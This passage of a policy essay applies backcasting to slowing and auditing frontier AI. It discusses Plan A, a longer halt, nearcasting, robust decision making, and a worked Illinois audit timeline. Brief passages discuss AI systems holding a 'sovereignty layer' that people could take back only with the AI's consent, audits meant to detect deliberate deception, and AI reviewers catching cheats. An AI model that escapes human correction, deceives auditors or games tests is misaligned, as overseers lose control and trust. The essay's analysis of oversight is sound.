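The American government in this story resembles the planner with perfect foresight in energy models. Such a planner is useful for finding out what the best policy could achieve, but much less so for finding out what happens if a later president abandons that policy. The American elections of 2032 and 2036 fall between the agreement and 2040, and a president who took office in 2029 would have to leave by January 2037. China would probably have a new leader too, since Xi Jinping turns 87 in 2040.

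Plan A relies partly on AI to keep these governments on course. It assumes that today's forecasting tools will grow into a wide range of trustworthy AI advisers, which voters, politicians and journalists will consult about the likely results of each policy. Alexander presents this as the plan's explanation of where the political will comes from. This is a large assumption, because there is little evidence on how well AI can forecast more than a few months ahead.

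Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that AI systems reliably do what people intend, governments give the systems control over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. People continue to make everyday policy, but if a leader tries to launch nuclear weapons without reason, the AI system that controls them refuses. Alexander argues that the remaining dangers, such as war or a breach of the agreement, come from people.

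This would solve the problem of short-lived planners by taking certain decisions away from them, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another *AI 2040* co-author, describe a decade that keeps "the whole thing reversible". That can be true until the handover. Afterwards, people could take these powers back only if the AI systems let them, so the outcome depends on the researchers having been right. One co-author conceded in an online discussion that making AI systems philosophically competent enough may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

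### Why the agreement has a deadline

A planner who can gain ten years might prefer fifty. Alexander gives three reasons from the plan for moving faster and adds a fourth that the main text leaves out.

The biggest problem is that agreements collapse. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. If the agreement on AI ends before anyone has used the time well, the race resumes.

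Cheating is another reason. The authors estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% and used them to develop dangerous AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Technology also keeps improving, so a system that now requires a data centre the size of a city may one day run on a university's computers. Inspectors could then no longer find everyone able to build it. Alexander adds that the world faces other dangers while it waits, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, some of which advanced AI could help prevent.

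The first condition is demanding. If the agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, the formula for a plan's survival gives it only a 31% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040. For an even chance, the yearly risk must be no higher than about 6%, or below 3% for a 25-year agreement.

Alexander's fourth reason can be put into numbers as well. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each ten years of delay halves this risk. Suppose also that the world has a yearly chance *h* of suffering some other catastrophe while it waits. After a delay of *T* years, the chance of avoiding both is

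(1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − 0.4 × 2^(−*T*/10))

| Yearly chance of another catastrophe | Best delay | Chance of avoiding both |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 years | 66% |
| 1% | 17 years | 74% |
| 0.5% | 26 years | 82% |

The figures are invented, and the model leaves out the possible collapse of the agreement, but it shows that people who agree about the danger of AI can still want very different delays. Someone who puts the other risks at 2% a year will want something close to Plan A, while someone who puts them at 0.5% will want a much longer halt. The best delay also depends on how quickly safety research progresses. If each five years of delay halved the risk from AI, the best delay with other risks at 1% a year would fall from 17 years to 13. Plan A expects AI systems as able as human geniuses to speed up that research enormously, which is one reason it does not propose a longer delay.

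### The case for a longer halt

The AI Futures Project lists a longer halt, "Plan S", among its alternatives. Some supporters want the halt to last more than 25 years. In the discussion under the group's announcement, an author replied that Plan S was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

One commenter there argued that restrictions on data centres are not enough, because researchers may discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Plan A makes all AI research public, which could help such a discovery spread. The commenter would instead restrict publication and allow only people with security clearance to do advanced research, as governments have done with some radar and nuclear research. The author who replied thought limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the developers' safety claims.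 Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, either could secretly use it. Openness mainly protects against cheating by a government or company, whereas secrecy mainly protects against the spread of a discovery that anyone could use.

Supporters of a halt also have to say how people would use the time. One suggestion is to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. A commenter compared the present situation to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired. An author replied that raising the whole world's intelligence would take at least 30 years and was unlikely even within 60. A backcast from a more intelligent world would therefore need a halt agreement that lasted longer than almost every arms control treaty so far.

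A stronger argument for the halt, in my planning terms, concerns what would follow a collapse.

 

Under Plan A, AI becomes more capable while the agreement is in force. If the agreement failed in 2036, the race would resume with systems as capable as human geniuses and far more chips than exist today. After a complete halt, the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped, and would go more slowly if both sides had destroyed many of their chips. But a halt would leave researchers without the AI systems that Plan A relies on for most of its safety research. A planner who expects an early collapse should therefore lean towards a halt, while one who expects the agreement to last a decade has more reason to choose Plan A.

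One participant in the discussion took a position in between, preferring to limit the supply of computing power tightly while letting research on algorithms continue. They thought this might gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

### Objections to the politics and the premise

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog admired the scenario's detail but objected that it leaves its political assumptions unstated. In the scenario, the country's leaders have accepted by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that any AI policy has to be a China policy. The reader argued that most politicians treat AI and China as separate matters. The reader also asked why a government that feared superintelligence would leave it to private companies when it could take them over. A takeover would put a different planner in charge of the pathway.

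An agreement with China looked uncertain in autumn 2026. Before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) expected little agreement on AI. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) also advised against ruling the two leaders out. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Plan A meets the first condition because it lets companies around the world catch up with the leaders, but the American government in the plan would still have to give up a lead that many American politicians want to keep.

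Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection to the plan, and in some ways the best, is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should sacrifice much to delay it. Alexander accepts that the argument for Plan A fails if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. A planner can partly prepare for both possibilities. Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready, and a government could develop it now without slowing AI development.

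The scenario's agreement, set in 2029, may also come too late. By November 2026, four months after publication, the group's own forecasts put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the agreement. The group had allowed for this, explaining that it needed a definite timeline for the story but wanted governments to act soon because it did not know how much time remained. But if monitoring takes two years to prepare and the agreement has to come in 2027, the work should have begun in 2025.

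None of these objections shows that another plan would do better. A follow-up post, *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), notes that nobody has publicly worked out a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth, and asks for competing scenarios. Critics can find the weak steps in Plan A partly because it has dates and named actors, which most AI strategies lack.

### A six-week delay

Slowing AI has also been tried on a much smaller scale. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued.

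In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project used its forecasters' model to estimate that a six-week delay by Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic would therefore have to wait 14 to 21 days for each day the world gained. Much of the difference probably comes from the research that Anthropic continues and from competitors that don't stop at all. Gaining the ten years that Plan A seeks would take more than 1,200 such six-week delays.

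*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) considers what the leading developers should do if no global agreement is possible. They could pause together, but only for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor, which might be two months or six. After that, someone else would take the lead and the pause would no longer slow the race. Alexander argues that they should save the pause until just before superintelligence, when the available AI systems could contribute most to safety research.

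The two kinds of delay therefore suit different planners. Anthropic decided on its own and can use all six weeks for its security work, whatever its competitors do. A parliament that needs five years to prepare a law gains at most a few days from Anthropic's decision. It could get the years it needs from an agreement like the one in Plan A, but only if several governments kept to it for longer than most of their leaders will be in office.

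## Forms of backcasting that suit short horizons and changing planners

Planners who can't count on an agreement to slow AI can still adapt backcasting by shortening the horizon, aiming for a good position instead of a finished future, preparing several routes, or tying their steps to what AI can do. Each change addresses a weakness in one of the method's assumptions but has drawbacks.

### Planning as if it happens soon

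Nearcasting drops the assumption that the end state lies decades away. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, proposed it in 2022 because the same action could look helpful under one theory of how AI would develop and harmful under another. A nearcaster supposes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, usually soon and through today's methods, and asks what people should do in that case. The nearcaster can then work with existing laws, companies and agencies instead of guessing what they will look like in 30 years.

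In his nearcast, Karnofsky imagines a company that expects, within about a year, to build AI that can automate science. The company trains its models by rewarding behaviour that people approve of. AI has many commercial uses, but the economy is not yet growing by more than 30% a year. The company can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a less careful competitor catching up.

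Most of these assumptions still hold. The AI Futures Project now expects AI research to be largely automated in 2027, developers still train models by reward, and American growth reached only 4.3% in a very good quarter. The assumption of spare time has held up least well. By Scott Alexander's figures, the leading developers together might be only two to six months ahead of the next competitor, so one of them acting alone probably could not wait six months, let alone 24. "Today's world" has changed too. By August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI did about three workdays of research for every workday done by a human, so a new nearcast would have to start from a company that already depends on AI.

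Karnofsky expected nearcasts to become outdated, and hoped that people would repeat them and learn from how the advice changed. The name comes from nowcasting, in which analysts estimate, for example, who would win an election held today. One early critic objected to the comparison because nearcasters, unlike nowcasters, can't soon check their work against results.

A nearcast can be worth making even for someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose that planning now improves the outcome by 10 points if it arrives within three years, but by only 1 point if it arrives later, because later planners will redo the work. The early case then deserves more attention than the later one if its probability is above about 9%. Even Ege Erdil, who expects slow progress, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. But the tenfold difference is invented,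 and if it were only twofold, the probability would have to be above a third.

The short horizon also rules out slow measures, which make up most of the Dutch transport plan. A nearcaster who takes today's institutions as given may never think of a goal that needs new ones.

### Aiming for a good position

Shortening the horizon does little to help planners who can't say what a good future looks like, or whose successors will want a different one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill suggests aiming for a "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on course for a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares this to people lost in the wilderness climbing to higher ground before they choose a direction.

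MacAskill rejects two alternatives. One is to design an ideal society and aim for it, but many past utopias now look dreadful. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one by one, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arise at once. For instance, people could not use it to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

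To describe a viatopia, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that help people steer, such as keeping many futures possible and making it likely that people will accept better arguments over time.

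This approach is attractive to a backcaster because successive planners no longer have to agree on an end state. Governments that disagree about what 2060 should look like may still agree that they want a lower risk of catastrophe by 2030.

However, it is hard to tell whether a society is on track for a destination that nobody can describe. A planner can measure wealth, and perhaps the risk of war, but has to assume that improving them leads towards the best futures. The items on the list can also conflict. New technology may raise the risk of catastrophe, and institutions that are hard to overturn may close off options. Somebody then has to rank the items, which revives disagreements about the final goal.

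People who solve problems one by one already pursue peace, wealth and health, so the two approaches may often recommend the same thing. A defender of markets could go further and argue that strong competition law and taxes on pollution and similar harms would let people find a good future without anyone planning it. Economic theory supports only a weaker claim, that under ideal conditions competitive markets reach a result in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Billions of people could still be poor under that result. A government could redistribute wealth first, but it would have to decide how much, which is again a choice about goals.

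A viatopia, like other general principles, has no lead time until someone turns it into specific conditions. One such condition is that outside experts can check the companies building the most powerful AI. People with very different hopes for the 2040s could want that.

### Several routes, with signals for switching

A classic backcast has one main route and assumes that outside conditions stay as the analyst set them. Climate change has made this assumption hard to defend in water management. *Advancing backcasting for transformative water management* (van der Voorn, Quist and Loorbach, 2026) builds on a method called backcasting for adaptive management. Planners use the backcast to set a long-term goal and adaptive management to correct course as they learn from the results of each decision. They prepare several pathways and work out each one's tipping point, the conditions under which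 it stops being effective. They switch to another pathway as conditions approach that point.

The signal to switch has to come early enough for planners to finish switching in time. Suppose a dike protects a town until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, and a new dike takes 20 years to build. The town has to start building by the time the sea has risen 40 centimetres, four fifths of the way to the tipping point.

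A planner who needs *L* months to switch has to start when a quantity that doubles every *d* months reaches a fraction 2^(−*L*/*d*) of the tipping point. If a new law takes two years, that fraction is 1/64 for an AI capability that doubles every four months and 1/16 for one that doubles every six. A planner who assumes six months when the true doubling time is four would set the signal four times too high. At 1/64 of a dangerous level, the capability may also be hard to detect, and a legislature will want stronger evidence before it acts.

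Switching therefore suits flood management, where planners commonly look 50 to 100 years ahead, better than it suits AI software. Even in water management, van der Voorn and colleagues call for more cases and experiments and warn that studies may lack ambition, expertise or resources.

If the signals would come too late, a planner can look for a plan that does tolerably well in most futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, without first deciding how likely each future is. They look for the conditions under which a promising plan fails, change the plan and test it again. They often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

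Suppose a government wants to be able to audit AI companies. It can hire a temporary team now, slowly build a permanent profession, or hire a small team and pass a law. The scores below, out of 10, are invented.

| Plan | If AI research is automated in 2027 | If it is automated in 2035 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary team | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Permanent profession | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Small team and a law | 6 | 7 | 2 |

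An official who thinks the 2027 case has a 20% chance would slightly prefer the permanent profession, which scores 7.4 on average, to the mixed plan, which scores 6.8. One who thinks it has an 80% chance would slightly prefer the temporary team, which scores 7.0, to the mixed plan, which scores 6.2. Each would lose less than one point by accepting the mixed plan but more than three by accepting the other's favourite, so they can agree on the mixed plan even though their forecasts differ.

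The method can't protect a plan against a future that nobody put in the model. Compromises also fail where partial measures don't work. For example, a small team might be unable to audit anyone.

Sometimes a planner does not need a backcast. The analyst first checks whether the goal seems reachable without structural change in a version of the method by Mattias Höjer and colleagues, summarised by Kishita and colleagues. If it does, ordinary planning is enough. Höjer and Mattsson would use a forecast for this check. But forecasts of AI progress can move by 18 months in a single quarter, so a planner might need a backcast for a goal in January and only ordinary planning in April. It seems safer to keep the backcast as long as any credible forecast shows the goal being missed.

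### Capability milestones and steps that outlast a planner

Analysts can put dates on a classic pathway because equipment wears out at a known rate. AI capabilities don't advance at a known rate, so a planner can tie a step to a capability milestone instead of a date. For example, an audit could be due once AI agents can do a certain share of research.

The milestone has to be observable. The AI Futures Project defines both its "Automated Coder" and its superhuman AI researcher by whether a company would rather lose its human staff than its AI. No company is likely to run that experiment, so a plan needs a stand-in, such as the share of research tasks that agents finish without help.

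Developers collect those figures themselves, and a company that faces new duties at 50% has a reason to report 49%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of leading developers, warns about this kind of problem and recommends that audit standards have lasting goals but let the tests change as AI does.

Milestones do nothing about the assumption that the planner will last. For that, a planner can favour steps that a successor with other goals would also keep. Suppose the chance of a new planner is *c* each year, and a new planner keeps a given step with probability *k*. The step survives three years with probability

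(1 − *c*(1 − *k*))³

If every new planner drops the step, halving *c* from 40% to 20% raises the step's chance of surviving from 22% to 51%. If *c* stays at 40% but nine in ten new planners would keep the step, its chance is 88%. Making a step useful to one's opponents can therefore improve its chance of surviving more than keeping one's own side in charge longer.

Training skilled people is a step of this kind, and so is building a service that has paying customers. But the steps everyone would keep are often the least demanding. A plan with only such steps may never reach the parts its opponents would resist, which may matter most.

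### A constructed example: auditing AI developers in time

In the following example, the laws, forecasts and published figures are real, but the planner, the goal and most of the durations are invented.

A coalition of officials and foundations wants outside auditors to be able to check frontier AI developers, the companies with the most capable systems, before AI research is largely automated. After that, a developer might change its systems faster than outsiders could examine them.

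The coalition first has to decide what counts as a check. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and in January 2026 they estimated when each would be feasible.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from outside, and some internal information | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Parts of the system's inner workings, internal records and staff | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
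| 3, high | Several years | Everything inside the models, with continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Auditors at level 2 can discover negligence and tell whether a company has published only its favourable test results. They are less likely to uncover deliberate deception, which levels 3 and 4 are meant to detect. The coalition picks level 2 because it can't count on the higher levels being ready. Its goal is now for auditors to have finished a level 2 audit of every leading developer, including the AI systems it uses internally, and for each developer to have had time to correct the faults they found. The audits have to cover internal systems because AI may automate research inside a company well before the company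 releases it.

### Working back to staff, access, standards and law

The AI Futures Project expects the milestone in 2027, so the coalition sets the end of that year as its deadline and works backwards. The audits take six months, and developers then need three months to correct faults, so the auditors have to start by April 2027. Four things must be ready by then.

| Preparation | Time needed | Latest start |
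|---|---|---|
| Access: agreements on what auditors may see and how they protect it | 4 months | December 2026 |
| Standards: a common account of what a level 2 audit includes | 6 months | October 2026 |
| Staff: recruiting and training auditors | 9 months | July 2026 |
| Law: a duty on developers to accept an audit | 18 months from signature | October 2025 |

The 18-month figure is the time Illinois allowed between the signing of its audit law and the start of the audit duty. The other times are guesses.

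By December 2026, three of the four latest start dates have passed. The coalition can't meet its deadline by doing everything in order, so it has to find substitutes. Customers, insurers and investors can press developers to agree to audits in their contracts before any law requires them. The first auditors can come from organisations that already test AI models and from universities, whose researchers have many of the necessary skills. They can use Brundage and colleagues' levels as a rough standard and improve the levels as they go.

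Access has no such substitute, because developers have to agree to it. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access but redacted much of their most informative evidence. The coalition should therefore begin with access agreements, although someone planning forwards would probably have begun with the law. Auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, as people already do in other industries.

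### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first American state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, the Act requires companies to hire an independent auditor every year if they had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

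The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from AI that the developer uses internally, which suits the coalition's goal. But the developer writes the framework, so an auditor could find that it has followed weak rules. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that state officials have no explicit right to see the unredacted report. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest developer covered.

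The law's thresholds for revenue and computing power are easy to verify, but neither measures how much research AI is doing. A developer could automate most of its research in 2027, and its first audit would still come no sooner.

### Dates compared with milestones

Under a timetable based on milestones, each audit could start when the developer's agents can finish half of all research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 13% of these tasks in March 2026 and 35% in October. If the rate keeps rising at the same pace, it will pass 50% in March 2027, just in time for an audit that starts in April.

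The next table shows what happens if, from December 2026, everything moves at the forecast speed, twice that speed or half that speed. Corrections are "early" if they end before AI research is automated and "late" if they end after. For Illinois, the table assumes that auditors start on the first possible day and take as long as the coalition's auditors. In every case, it assumes that staff, access and standards are ready.

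| Speed of progress | AI research automated | Illinois law | Coalition's dates | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | Mid-June 2027 | 15.5 months late | 6.5 months late | 4.5 months late |
| As forecast | End of 2027 | 9 months late | On time | On time |
| Half as fast | End of January 2029 | 4 months early | 13 months early | 9 months early |

The milestone helps most when progress is fast, but not enough, because it starts the audit two months earlier without shortening the audit or the corrections. To finish in time at double speed, the coalition would have had to start the audits by mid-September 2026, nine months before mid-June 2027. OpenAI's agents were then probably finishing a little under a third of those tasks, so the milestone would have to be set at about that level instead of 50%. A cautious coalition would conclude that the audits should already have begun.

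Milestones also bunch the work. If six developers pass 50% in the same month and each audit needs 20 people, the coalition needs 120 auditors at once. If it scheduled audits by date, it could audit three developers in each half of the year with a staff of 60.

### If progress is slower

If AI research is automated much later, the early audits lose most of their value. An audit finished in December 2027 would be very little help in assessing a company that automated its research in 2035. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make some findings misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

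The Illinois law does better here. If the milestone comes at the end of 2035, auditors will have had eight yearly rounds to learn the work, and steady demand will have given them a reason to stay in the profession. If the law works as intended, Höjer's rule would apply and ordinary planning would be enough. A plan based only on milestones could fail badly if the agents' success rate stalled at 45%. No audit would ever start, even though AI would be doing much of the research, and the trained auditors would find other jobs.

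The coalition can ask for an audit at the milestone or in January 2028, whichever comes first, and every year after that. It can also match the kind of check to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors could examine a company's management and safety culture once a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use software to monitor systems that change daily.

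### If the government changes

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) reports that Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and suggests that a federal AI standard could follow. Such a standard could help or harm the Illinois audits. A bipartisan draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper describes a federal draft under which the government would license private organisations to audit large developers.

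If Congress overrode state laws in mid-2027 without requiring audits, Illinois could not enforce its audit duty until mid-2030. Under the Illinois law, compliance with federal rules counts as a substitute only if those rules also require independent audits, but a federal law that overrode the whole act would override that clause too. If Congress did require audits, the coalition would lose the state law but keep nearly everything else, since the same auditors could work under federal licences.

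Illinois looks unlikely to repeal SB 315 for now. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework in Search of a Governance System* (2026).

The coalition can prepare for a hostile federal government by making audits useful for other purposes. An administration that dismisses talk of catastrophe may still want to know whether a foreign government could steal American models, and hospitals and insurers want to know whether a system is reliable. Brundage and colleagues' proposal covers theft and unreliable behaviour as well as misuse, so auditors would have several groups of customers. But a new government might keep the security checks and drop the rest. Auditors would still have work, but there might be nobody outside the companies checking what happens when AI does the research.

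### If the auditors rely on AI

With too few trained people, auditors will be tempted to leave much of the reading and testing to AI, which could save a lot of time. If AI cut the audit from six months to three, the milestone plan at double speed would still finish 1.5 months late, but the auditors would have reported before AI research was automated.

The danger is that the auditor's AI has the same blind spots as the developer's. Suppose a developer's systems have 100 serious faults, and the developer uses its own model to find and correct 80 of them. If the auditor uses a different model that also finds 80% of faults, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, it will find 16 of the remaining 20. If the auditor uses the developer's model in the same way, it may find none, because the remaining faults are the ones that model misses. The second audit report would list fewer faults, although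 the systems would be less safe.

Auditors can test their AI by planting faults and counting how many it finds. If it finds 40 out of 50, its true detection rate for such faults is probably between 67% and 89%. But auditors learn little from this test about how well the AI finds faults that nobody thought to plant. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat, but all the cheats were ways around the same kind of faulty test.

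The Illinois law bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, but that probably does not stop an auditor from using the model it is auditing. An earlier version of the bill, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an audit report to describe its methods and list the people involved, so the report would probably show heavy use of AI. The coalition's own contracts could also require auditors to use a model from another company, preferably one that has already passed an audit, and require people to interview the staff and sign the conclusions. These requirements would slow the audit, and the coalition has no time to spare at double speed.
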